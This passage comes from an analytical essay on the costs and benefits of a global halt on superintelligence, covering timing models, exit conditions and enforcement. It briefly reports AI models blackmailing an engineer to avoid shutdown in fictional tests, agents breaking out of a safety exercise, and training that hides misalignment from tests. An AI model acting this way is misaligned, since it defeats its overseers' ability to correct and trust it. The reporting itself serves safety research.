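| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when research moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is very high. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people gain little by waiting and many die in the meantime.

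These figures depend on what people value. When the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. If people care 3 per cent less about each year than the one before, the best wait rises to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for much less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it is best not to wait at all. If people are somewhat cautious about gambling with the life they have, the best wait goes back up to 1.1 years.

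Bostrom also thinks a pause is most useful late in development. In a more detailed model, he assumes that researchers make their fastest progress on safety once they have the dangerous system to study. They remove risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months, then 25 per cent for a year, and much more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to build the system quickly, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

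MIRI's draft agreement would stop development well before anyone builds a superintelligence. On Bostrom's assumptions this wastes time, but his model puts the catastrophe at launch, so developers can study a finished superintelligence in the laboratory for a year without the study itself causing the disaster. In July, OpenAI agents far less capable than a superintelligence broke out of a safety exercise. If a system can escape while researchers are still testing it, the safest time to stop is before they build it.

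### The break-even rule

A simple rule gives most of Bostrom's results without the full model. Let m be the chance of dying in a given year, and suppose a safe superintelligence would end that risk. Let p be the chance that building it now ends in catastrophe, and d the amount by which another year of research would reduce p. People who build now reach the good outcome with probability 1 − p. People who wait have to survive the year first, and then face the lower risk, so waiting is better if

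(1 − m)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

Rearranging gives d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m). Since m is small, this is very nearly

d > m(1 − p)

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as p falls by more than m(1 − p) a year. The formula multiplies m by 1 − p because someone who dies during the wait loses only a chance of a good outcome.

Carlsmith uses a lower m than Bostrom does, 0.75 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. He also applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole, which faces perhaps a 0.1 per cent chance each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. With p at 20 per cent, the three figures give very different answers:

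| Background risk each year (m) | p must fall each year by more than | Best wait if research removes a tenth of p each year | p when the wait ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (people now alive, Bostrom) | 2 percentage points | Less than a year | About 20% |
| 0.75% (people now alive, Carlsmith) | 0.6 points | About 10 years | 7% |
| 0.1% (civilisation, Carlsmith) | 0.08 points | More than 28 years | 1% |

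The first year of waiting removes a tenth of the 20 per cent risk, or 2 points, so with Bostrom's m it almost exactly breaks even. (He gets a wait of eight months because he also counts the years people live while they wait.) With Carlsmith's m, people should wait about ten years, until removing a tenth of the remaining risk no longer outweighs a year's deaths.

Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by dividing one by the 40 years that the average person has left. Carlsmith suspects that this is too high, and for a short delay it is. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, whereas 2.5 per cent would be about 200 million. The two percentages differ because the world's population is fairly young, so few of the people alive today will die next year, though their death rate will climb as they age. Carlsmith's figure is therefore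 better for a halt of a few years, but it is too low for a halt of several decades, since most people alive today would be old by then.

Carlsmith thinks research could easily reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, at least for several years, though perhaps not for decades. That seems plausible if the risk is 20 per cent and researchers have hardly begun on the easier problems. But nobody has measured p, let alone how fast it falls, and the rule doesn't help people who disagree about both. Carlsmith finds that supporters of restraint sometimes treat a halt as obviously worthwhile even if the risk from AI is 1 per cent or less. That conflicts with the rule, because at 1 per cent even the civilisation in the last row has to reduce the risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year to justify waiting, which is a tenth of the remaining risk.

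The best length of delay also varies from person to person. A man of 80 in a rich country has about a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year, so with p at 20 per cent he should agree to wait only if p falls by at least 4 points a year. Many of the leaders who would have to agree to a halt are in their seventies or older. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for the world. An earlier analysis by D. Binder, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more.

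### What the rule leaves out

The rule gives no value to life before superintelligence. Suppose the risk were 99 per cent and no research could lower it. Under the rule, people should build at once, because a 1 per cent chance of a very long life is better than none. Under Bostrom's full model, which counts the 40 years they would give up, they should never build. The omission also matters if superintelligence does less for medicine than he hopes. Suppose it adds only 20 years to the average life. With Bostrom's other figures and a 20 per cent risk, waiting is worthwhile if p falls by just 0.3 points a year, instead of nearly 2.

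Carlsmith doubts that people want what the model implies they should. If they did, they would be devoting their lives to surviving until superintelligence arrives, and hardly anyone is. Most people may not have thought about it, but it is at least as likely that they value their thousandth year of life less than their next year.

The largest omission from the first two rows of the table is future generations, who would never be born if everyone died. Carlsmith calls ignoring them a glaring moral omission. The last row roughly accounts for them by using the probability that civilisation survives. Someone who gave them great weight would accept millions of ordinary deaths for a small increase in that probability, which is a terrible thing to ask of the people who would die. Governments usually put their own living citizens first, so the person-affecting view is a fair guide to some of the pressure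 they would face.

The rule also covers only the next year. Research that goes slowly this year may speed up next year, for instance after someone finds a new method, which would make a wait that looked pointless worthwhile. The background risk may also change during a halt. If existing AI makes biological weapons easier to develop, each year of waiting becomes riskier.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. When a critic complained that the calculation assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems, Bostrom replied, in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics. In the paper, Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a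 real pause could go wrong and says that his models don't support any particular policy. Even so, the paper shows that a halt would lead to deaths, and anyone who proposes waiting decades ought to take them into account.

### Wealth or longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of growth. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what they consume in a year. Under these assumptions, the growth is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, after which people should stop using the AI.

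When they should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which Jones represents by a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. They should then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should never start, for either value of γ. Jones made up both risks for illustration, and the results depend heavily on them.

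A second model has a single risk at the start instead of one that builds up. These are the largest risks worth taking:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists mostly assume that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. At 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth. Longer lives can justify a larger risk. An extra decade of good health doesn't lose its value as extra wealth does, and people can trade a risk of extinction directly against a risk of dying from cancer, since both are risks of death.

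Lost economic output is a weak reason to refuse a halt. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. By that standard, a halt that cut the risk of death from AI by one percentage point could be worth having even if it caused a deep recession. It would be much harder to justify if it delayed a cure for ageing.

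Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, and assumes that not using it is safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner drop the second assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A state risk, such as that of nuclear war, builds up for as long as people live with a dangerous technology, while a transition risk comes from the step to a new one. Over 50 years, a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to nearly 5 per cent, and a society that developed good defences in 25 years would face only about half of that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage and, as they get richer, are willing to give up more for safety. In their December 2025 revision, they find that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and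 may well be high.

This is a good argument against stopping all technology, but supporters of a halt want to stop only frontier AI, and work on vaccines or on detecting new diseases would continue. The 2024 result is about speeding up every field equally. The paper also makes exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk, and a race to build superintelligence could easily be both. A contributor to the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case for speed fails if the danger from AI peaks high enough. That seems right, since moving faster helps when the risk depends on how long the dangerous period lasts, but not when haste makes a disaster more likely.

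### Keeping the benefits with limited AI

If longer lives are the main benefit lost in a halt, AI that is useful for medicine and little else might still provide much of that benefit. Aguirre's rule against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system would allow this. A program that designs drugs doesn't need the ability to run a company, and a very capable general system can suggest experiments without having the autonomy to carry them out.

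Such tools would make a halt less harmful by providing some of the benefits directly and by reducing the risk of dying while waiting for the rest. Suppose they halved the yearly death rate from 0.75 per cent. A safe superintelligence would then have only the other half to remove, so with p at 20 per cent, waiting would be worthwhile if research reduced p by 0.3 points a year instead of 0.6. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the risk of dying from ageing will fall by 90 per cent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for superintelligence and run about the same risk of dying first as they would now run in less than ten.

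Bostrom doesn't expect this soon, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But a superintelligence's treatments would need testing too. His model assumes that the death rate drops as soon as the launch succeeds. If the drop took ten years, people who died in the meantime would gain nothing from an early launch. A superintelligence might find ways to test drugs much faster, though narrower systems may be able to use some of them too.

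Carlsmith expects the trade-offs of restraint to be worse than people like Aguirre hope, and warns its supporters not to play them down. Medical research requires choosing which problems to work on, connecting results from different fields and noticing when an approach has failed. AI that could do all of this by itself would be both general and autonomous. With limited AI, people would have to do this work, and they would be much slower. They would also have to stop companies from adding the missing autonomy, which often only requires writing a scaffold around an existing model.

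So limited AI probably wouldn't replace superintelligence, but it could still provide some of its benefits. MIRI's draft agreement would keep today's models running and allow new ones for drug discovery, so the loss from a halt would be the difference between what those models could do and what frontier models would have done. That difference may be small for a halt of a few years, since hospitals and laboratories have barely begun to use the AI they already have, but it would grow the longer the halt lasted. Carlsmith regards both a global pause and a reliance on tool AI as stages on the way to something else, and thinks it would be a serious mistake never to develop superintelligence.

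### Who would hold the power

Some of the harms of a halt could be political. Someone would have to enforce it, and that could involve more than surveillance of researchers. Among the ways restraint could do more harm than good, Carlsmith worries most that it could concentrate power. This problem looks manageable within one country. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve or forbid training runs without owning a model. But rival countries have no neutral body that they would all trust with their secrets. Governments might therefore merge all frontier work into a single project, or leave enforcement to whichever country had the strongest army. Either arrangement would give whoever ran it extraordinary power over everyone else.

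Bostrom adds that a strong system of control could push the world in a totalitarian direction. A ban by one government could also be dangerous if it exempted national security, because AI work would then move from companies to the armed forces, with less outside scrutiny and a greater risk that someone would use it to stage a coup. He thinks an international ban with effective inspections might avoid this second danger, because it would cover armies too.

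The usual reply is that racing also concentrates power, since the winner might be one company or one government. Carlsmith accepts that a halt could help here by giving people time to work out checks on those who control AI. Even a government that didn't believe in rogue AI might join to keep a rival from using AI to gain military supremacy. The members could also divide oversight among several bodies, publish their decisions, and have the enforcement powers lapse after some years unless renewed. But requiring renewal would give every member a regular opportunity to let the halt collapse.

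The seriousness of this worry depends largely on the kind of halt. Under a plain ban, inspectors could close data centres but would have no active frontier project to seize. The danger is greater in plans that continue development under joint control, because somebody would control the most capable systems in the world. A stricter halt is therefore safer in this respect, but it gives up more of the benefits.

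Democracies could also lose ground to authoritarian states. This is one of Amodei's main objections to not building AI, and Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. If only democracies restrained their companies, authoritarian countries could catch up and perhaps achieve permanent military and economic dominance. Even in a joint halt, the leading country might lose its advantage, because other countries would have time to catch up in secret or because it would have to share its methods so that they could check its work.

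Whether a halt is worth an added risk of dictatorship depends on how much it changes the chances of dictatorship and extinction, as well as on how bad each would be. So it isn't enough to answer that dictatorship is better than extinction, and Carlsmith isn't convinced that this settles the matter. Suppose a halt raised the chance of permanent authoritarian rule by 5 percentage points. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 10 points, it would be worthwhile even for someone who thought the two outcomes equally bad. If it lowered the chance of extinction by only 2 points, it would do more harm than good even for someone who thought authoritarian rule half as bad as extinction.

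A halt that binds every country need not change who is ahead. A country loses the most ground if it stops alone, and less as more countries join and inspectors get better at finding secret projects. Some country may still refuse to sign. Finke imagines one that was far behind acquiring enough chips to catch up with the members. Finke suggests letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. Members would then have a chance to restart before the outsider overtook them, but a member that had grown tired of the halt could use the same clause to leave.

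## Whether alignment is needed in the end

Even if nobody left a halt early, its participants would have to decide what came after it. If the halt were temporary, they would still face the alignment problem when it ended, while a permanent ban would have to hold for as long as people were able to build a superintelligence. Supporters of stopping disagree about which to aim for, and so about whether anyone still has to work out how to align a superintelligence.

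### Resume after solving alignment

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest this might require alignment researchers to have spent years successfully solving the problems they took on, and a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. It might also require strong government controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for handling mass unemployment.

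On this plan, the halt removes the risk only while it lasts, and a lasting remedy depends on solving alignment, which nobody has done. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders who had planned for a long halt could end it sooner. They also admit that the agreement might not last long enough. Leaders might have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and they might then resume development because the halt was failing, even if nobody had solved alignment.

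AI systems might speed up progress on alignment by doing the research. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on this because human researchers are few and slow, and a hard version of the problem could take them a very long time without AI's help. Scher and colleagues call relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble. An AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem, and a stronger one that might solve it is the kind of system they fear. The AI would also have to be aligned already, or its developers would need a way to get honest work out of a misaligned system.

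### Make people smarter first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect alignment to be too hard for people as they are now. According to Carlsmith, they would use the time gained from a halt to raise human intelligence above that of today's geniuses, and then have the enhanced researchers solve alignment.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives a short argument for human intelligence amplification, or HIA. Making people less intelligent presumably wouldn't lower the risk of extinction. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. So raising it would probably lower the risk. This is reasonable as far as it goes, though extra intelligence would also help anyone who was trying to build superintelligence in secret. It also leaves out how long the change would take, which matters a great deal for a halt.

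Some enthusiasts expect enormous gains in intelligence. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* writes that the human gene pool already contains enough variation for a person with a predicted IQ of around 1,700, more than a hundred standard deviations above average, though not in a single step. Nobody has measured whether the small effects of so many genes keep adding up that far, so the figure means very little. Much smaller gains could still be useful.

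Carlsmith expects any method of enhancing biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop it and produce the enhanced people, who would then have to do the research at the speed of a human brain. If the method worked only on embryos, the enhanced people would also need about 20 years to grow up. If an agreement had an even chance of failing each decade, in line with an estimate reported by a co-author of Plan A, it would have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years.

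Whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a person's brain in software closely enough to keep its abilities and motives, would avoid some of this delay. Emulated researchers could work much faster than people, and there could be many copies of each. Carlsmith thinks the technology is quite far away, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort might bring it closer. Capable AI could also help, but the halt would have to permit that AI and leave enough chips running for it.

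Enhancement would probably postpone the alignment problem rather than avoid it. At some point the enhanced researchers would have to experiment on real AI systems, and somebody would have to decide when that was safe. Carlsmith adds that people with extraordinary abilities might themselves seek power at everyone else's expense.

### Never build it

Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence is impossible. On The Great Simplification, he compared it to building a perpetual motion machine. Developers would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however much the AI improved itself and whoever tried to hack it. He said he uses the 99 per cent figure for extinction simply to express this impossibility, and that the number of nines has no further meaning.

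He argues that engineers can check a program that books flights because they know what its mistakes would look like, such as a flight that leaves after the traveller is due to arrive, but that they can't list the possible mistakes of a system that invents new physics. A dangerous system might also escape during the test. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, he says there is no precedent for less capable agents staying in charge of more capable ones indefinitely.

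These are good reasons to expect control to be very hard, but they don't prove it impossible. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* treats the question as settled, based on a paper that Yampolskiy published in 2022. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, a law they have tested for well over a century, but nobody has found a comparable law about intelligence and control. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict what every possible program will do, but developers only need to find one program that they can control. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence, because the less capable party didn't design the more capable one in any earlier case.

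Yampolskiy is right that any constant risk of failure, however small, leads to failure eventually. The same is true of a permanent ban:

| Chance that the ban fails in a given year | Chance that it lasts 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 6.7% (an even chance of failing within ten years) | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |

A ban has a real chance of lasting for ever only if it gets safer with age. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of failing in its first decade, 25 per cent in its second, 12.5 per cent in its third, and so on. It then has about a 29 per cent chance of never failing. Habit and stronger institutions might make a ban safer in this way, but cheaper computing and better methods would make it easier to break. (A ban that failed wouldn't necessarily mean catastrophe, since governments might restore it before anyone finished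 a superintelligence.)

Some people might want a permanent ban even if control were possible, because they think superintelligence is unnecessary. Yampolskiy also thinks it is unnecessary. Instead of training models on all available data, he would have developers train each one for a single job, such as predicting how proteins fold, with a person using it as a tool. He expects this to bring all the economic and scientific benefits. Carlsmith doubts that narrow tools would do so well.

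Yampolskiy's argument for leaders who care more about power than safety is that whoever builds a system more capable than all of humanity will no longer be in charge, whether that is the Chinese Communist Party or an American president. Self-interest might well sustain a ban better than goodwill would. But the argument works only on leaders who believe they would lose control, and a leader who expected to control the system would have a strong reason to break the ban.

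If Yampolskiy is right, the conditions in MIRI's draft for lifting its temporary halt will never be met, and the halt will amount to a permanent ban. So he and MIRI can ask governments for much the same thing today while expecting different outcomes.

### Temporary bans that stayed

A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. Some temporary bans do end, as when biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in 1974 and resumed them within a few years under safety rules. But others last much longer than planned. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month suspension of its plan to keep its nuclear power stations running longer. It never revived the plan, and the last stations closed in 2023. Many countries have banned human cloning for decades and show no sign of lifting the bans.

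Critics of a long pause on AI see several reasons it might go the same way. Developers may never be able to prove that a new system isn't hiding its intentions. The longer the pause lasted, the more unused chips and methods might accumulate, so lifting it could cause a frightening jump in capability. People who wanted to protect their jobs would defend the pause whatever happened in alignment research.

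This should worry supporters of a temporary halt, but it is mildly encouraging for Yampolskiy, because it suggests that bans can last. But human cloning is a poor guide to how well a ban on superintelligence would hold, because few people want to clone a person and nobody expects to gain military supremacy by doing so. Somebody may also break even a strong taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a court sent him to prison for three years, and the taboo survived. If a secret project built a superintelligence, however, there might be nobody able to restore the ban.

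Governments that took a halt seriously might keep it in law too long, perhaps for decades, while those with the most to gain from cheating might quietly stop obeying it too soon.

### A halt as a way-station

Carlsmith thinks people won't be able to avoid building superintelligence forever. Too many groups may become able to build it, new leaders may withdraw their countries from an agreement to halt, and governments can't reliably police research on algorithms. Stricter enforcement would help, but it would require powers that are harder to sustain and more dangerous in themselves. He therefore treats a halt as a temporary stage that is useful only if people can use it to reach something safer.

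He also thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause in which researchers solve alignment, after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer rules like those some AI companies have set themselves, under which a developer has to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability. The rules would remain in force at the next level, where the problem might be different.

Carlsmith would let the standard change with circumstances. If covert projects were catching up, the members might reasonably accept weaker evidence of safety than they had once demanded. The standard would then fall just as the pressure to race was rising, which is uncomfortable, but a higher standard wouldn't help much if somebody else was about to build a superintelligence without one. Carlsmith also warns against insisting on a formal proof or near-unanimity among experts, since other dangers continue while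 people wait.

### What would raise the limit

A temporary halt needs an exit condition, the standard that developers must meet before they may resume. There is little precedent for one. Finke reviewed the main nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke imagines a limit on training compute that rises in steps. A good condition for raising the limit would track the real danger, even though companies would have a lot of money at stake. Everyone would have to be able to tell when developers had met the condition, and it would have to leave governments enough freedom that they preferred staying in the agreement to breaking it. These aims conflict because the conditions that are easiest to check tend to reveal the least about the danger.

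| What would raise the limit | Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody | Developers prepare to race on that day and lobby against renewal, whatever the danger |
| A period with few AI incidents | Whoever counts them | Opponents of resuming could stage an incident, and the good behaviour of old models is weak evidence about new ones |
| Agreement among experts | A council that the members appoint | Governments may be more or less cautious than the council |
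| Solutions to a list of technical problems | The same kind of council | The list may leave out the problem that matters |
| The creation of a global AI project | The members | A country whose participation is essential can block it |
| A standard written during the halt | A new organisation, then the members | The members may never agree on it |

Experts would first need a clear question. Governments could ask them whether ending the agreement would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. But some governments might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, and wouldn't want a council to decide for them. A list of technical problems to solve first would be more definite. The most demanding version would require a proof that a system obeys its safety requirements. AI has become good at writing proofs, but people would still have to state mathematically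 what it should prove, and it is hard to write down everything that counts as harm.

Practical tests have a different weakness, which is that a system can pass one and then fail a similar one. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. Nobody found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the first result had been the exit condition, governments would have raised the limit too early.

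Finke recommends starting the halt before settling how it ends. A new organisation would have five years to propose standards covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the members would have to accept them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. The precedent is the protection of the ozone layer, where countries committed to research in 1985 and set limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. With AI, the limits would come first because the technology develops much faster.

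The rule for what happens when members can't agree may matter more than the standards themselves. Under Finke's plan, the halt expires unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wants to race can end it by refusing. Under MIRI's draft, the halt continues if either the United States or China vetoes a higher limit. The other country could still leave after 12 months' notice, but during that year the coalition could take steps to ensure that it lacked the means to build superintelligence. Someone who thinks resuming too early would probably cause extinction should prefer MIRI's rule, though it makes an unintended permanent ban more likely.

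### Approving a step without giving away secrets

Inside one country, a regulator could approve new models much as regulators approve new aircraft. A company would submit detailed evidence that its model was safe, including its training plans, and the regulator could punish staff who leaked the company's methods.

Carlsmith doubts that this would work between rival powers. Suppose an American company wanted to build a more capable model, and an international body had to approve it. China would want people it trusted on that body, and the United States would expect them to pass on any methods they learned about. If China also had a covert project, it could use those methods at once, and the halt would become harder to sustain. An American project could benefit from Chinese secrets in the same way.

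MIRI's draft has a mild form of this problem, because American and Chinese inspectors have to approve each run in the monitored range. Inspectors would see the data on the developer's own premises, which gives some protection. At first there would also be little worth stealing, because the draft keeps runs small and allows only methods from an approved list. But the secrecy problem would be worst when the halt was supposed to be ending, because developers would want approval for new methods as the limit rose, and rivals would be keen to copy them.

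Governments could remove the problem by publishing everything, as Plan A proposes, but the leading country would then give up its advantage in methods, and every covert project would get those methods too. Governments could instead refuse to approve anything, which would protect their secrets but leave no way out of the halt. Or one coalition could impose restraint on its rivals without giving them a say, but that would concentrate power dangerously.

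Carlsmith hopes AI systems might help by examining the evidence and revealing only a verdict. Harack and colleagues have designed something similar for checking that computing jobs obey the rules. But deciding whether a new model is safe takes much more judgement than checking a job against a limit, and both governments would have to trust the AI that made the decision. Until there is a trustworthy way to do this, two countries could agree on what counts as safe and still be unable to show each other that a model met the standard.

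### Alignment research during a halt

If researchers could solve alignment only by building stronger models, a halt that waited for the solution would never end. Work from 2026 suggests that they can learn a good deal from existing models, but it is unclear whether the lessons will hold for much stronger ones.

In an earlier study, some leading AI models blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this, mostly using older and smaller versions of Anthropic's Claude. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

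They then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples closer to the test, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns later. Two models trained on documents with different principles could end up with different values after identical alignment training.

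Research like this could continue during a halt. Training a model on 85 million tokens would take about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, even if the model used a trillion weights for every token. That is a twentieth of what MIRI's draft lets anyone use without telling inspectors. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and earns rewards, would add to the total, but the limit leaves plenty of room for it.

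The results are less reassuring about superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements when they applied their methods to newer Claude models, but they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods will work as models become more capable. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they write that aligning superintelligence is still unsolved. After the training, what a model reported as Claude's beliefs still differed from what it reported as its own, even in Claude Opus 4.5. Their audits can't yet rule out situations in which that model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

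During a halt, researchers could get some evidence about stronger models by developing a method on small models and then testing it on the strongest existing model, which they had kept out of the earlier work. If the method worked, they would know it had survived one increase in capability. They would still have to guess whether it would survive the next one, and that guess would matter most for a system able to deceive them.

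The blackmail experiments also suggest a problem with using tests to decide when a halt should end. Training on scenarios close to the test reduced the misbehaviour it measured but didn't improve the results of a separate audit. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training makes misalignment harder to detect. A company that knew which tests would end a halt could hide misalignment in the same way, perhaps without meaning to. Inspectors would need tests that developers hadn't seen, and rival governments would have to agree on them without showing them to their own companies.

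Carlsmith would want AI to do much of the alignment research, so the halt would have to leave capable models and many chips available for it. Inspectors would then have to distinguish AIs studying alignment from AIs inventing better training methods. Sometimes the same work would do both, since making an agent more reliable also lets companies sell it for more kinds of jobs.

### Two ways the claim can survive

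A halt can still be called a known fix if it never has to end, because people could then leave alignment unsolved, as Yampolskiy recommends. But the ban would have to become harder to break as superintelligence became easier to build, and people would have to accept the enforcement and the loss of whatever a safe superintelligence could have done for them. People today can't know that future generations will keep accepting this.

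The claim that a halt is a known fix also holds if "fix" means a way of buying time. Several years without more capable models could be very valuable, and Gan's simulations suggest that matched safety research during a pause would make the later race less dangerous. But someone would have to use those years well. If governments spent five years only on enforcing a halt, they would know no more about alignment at the end than at the start, and more people would be able to build the systems they feared.
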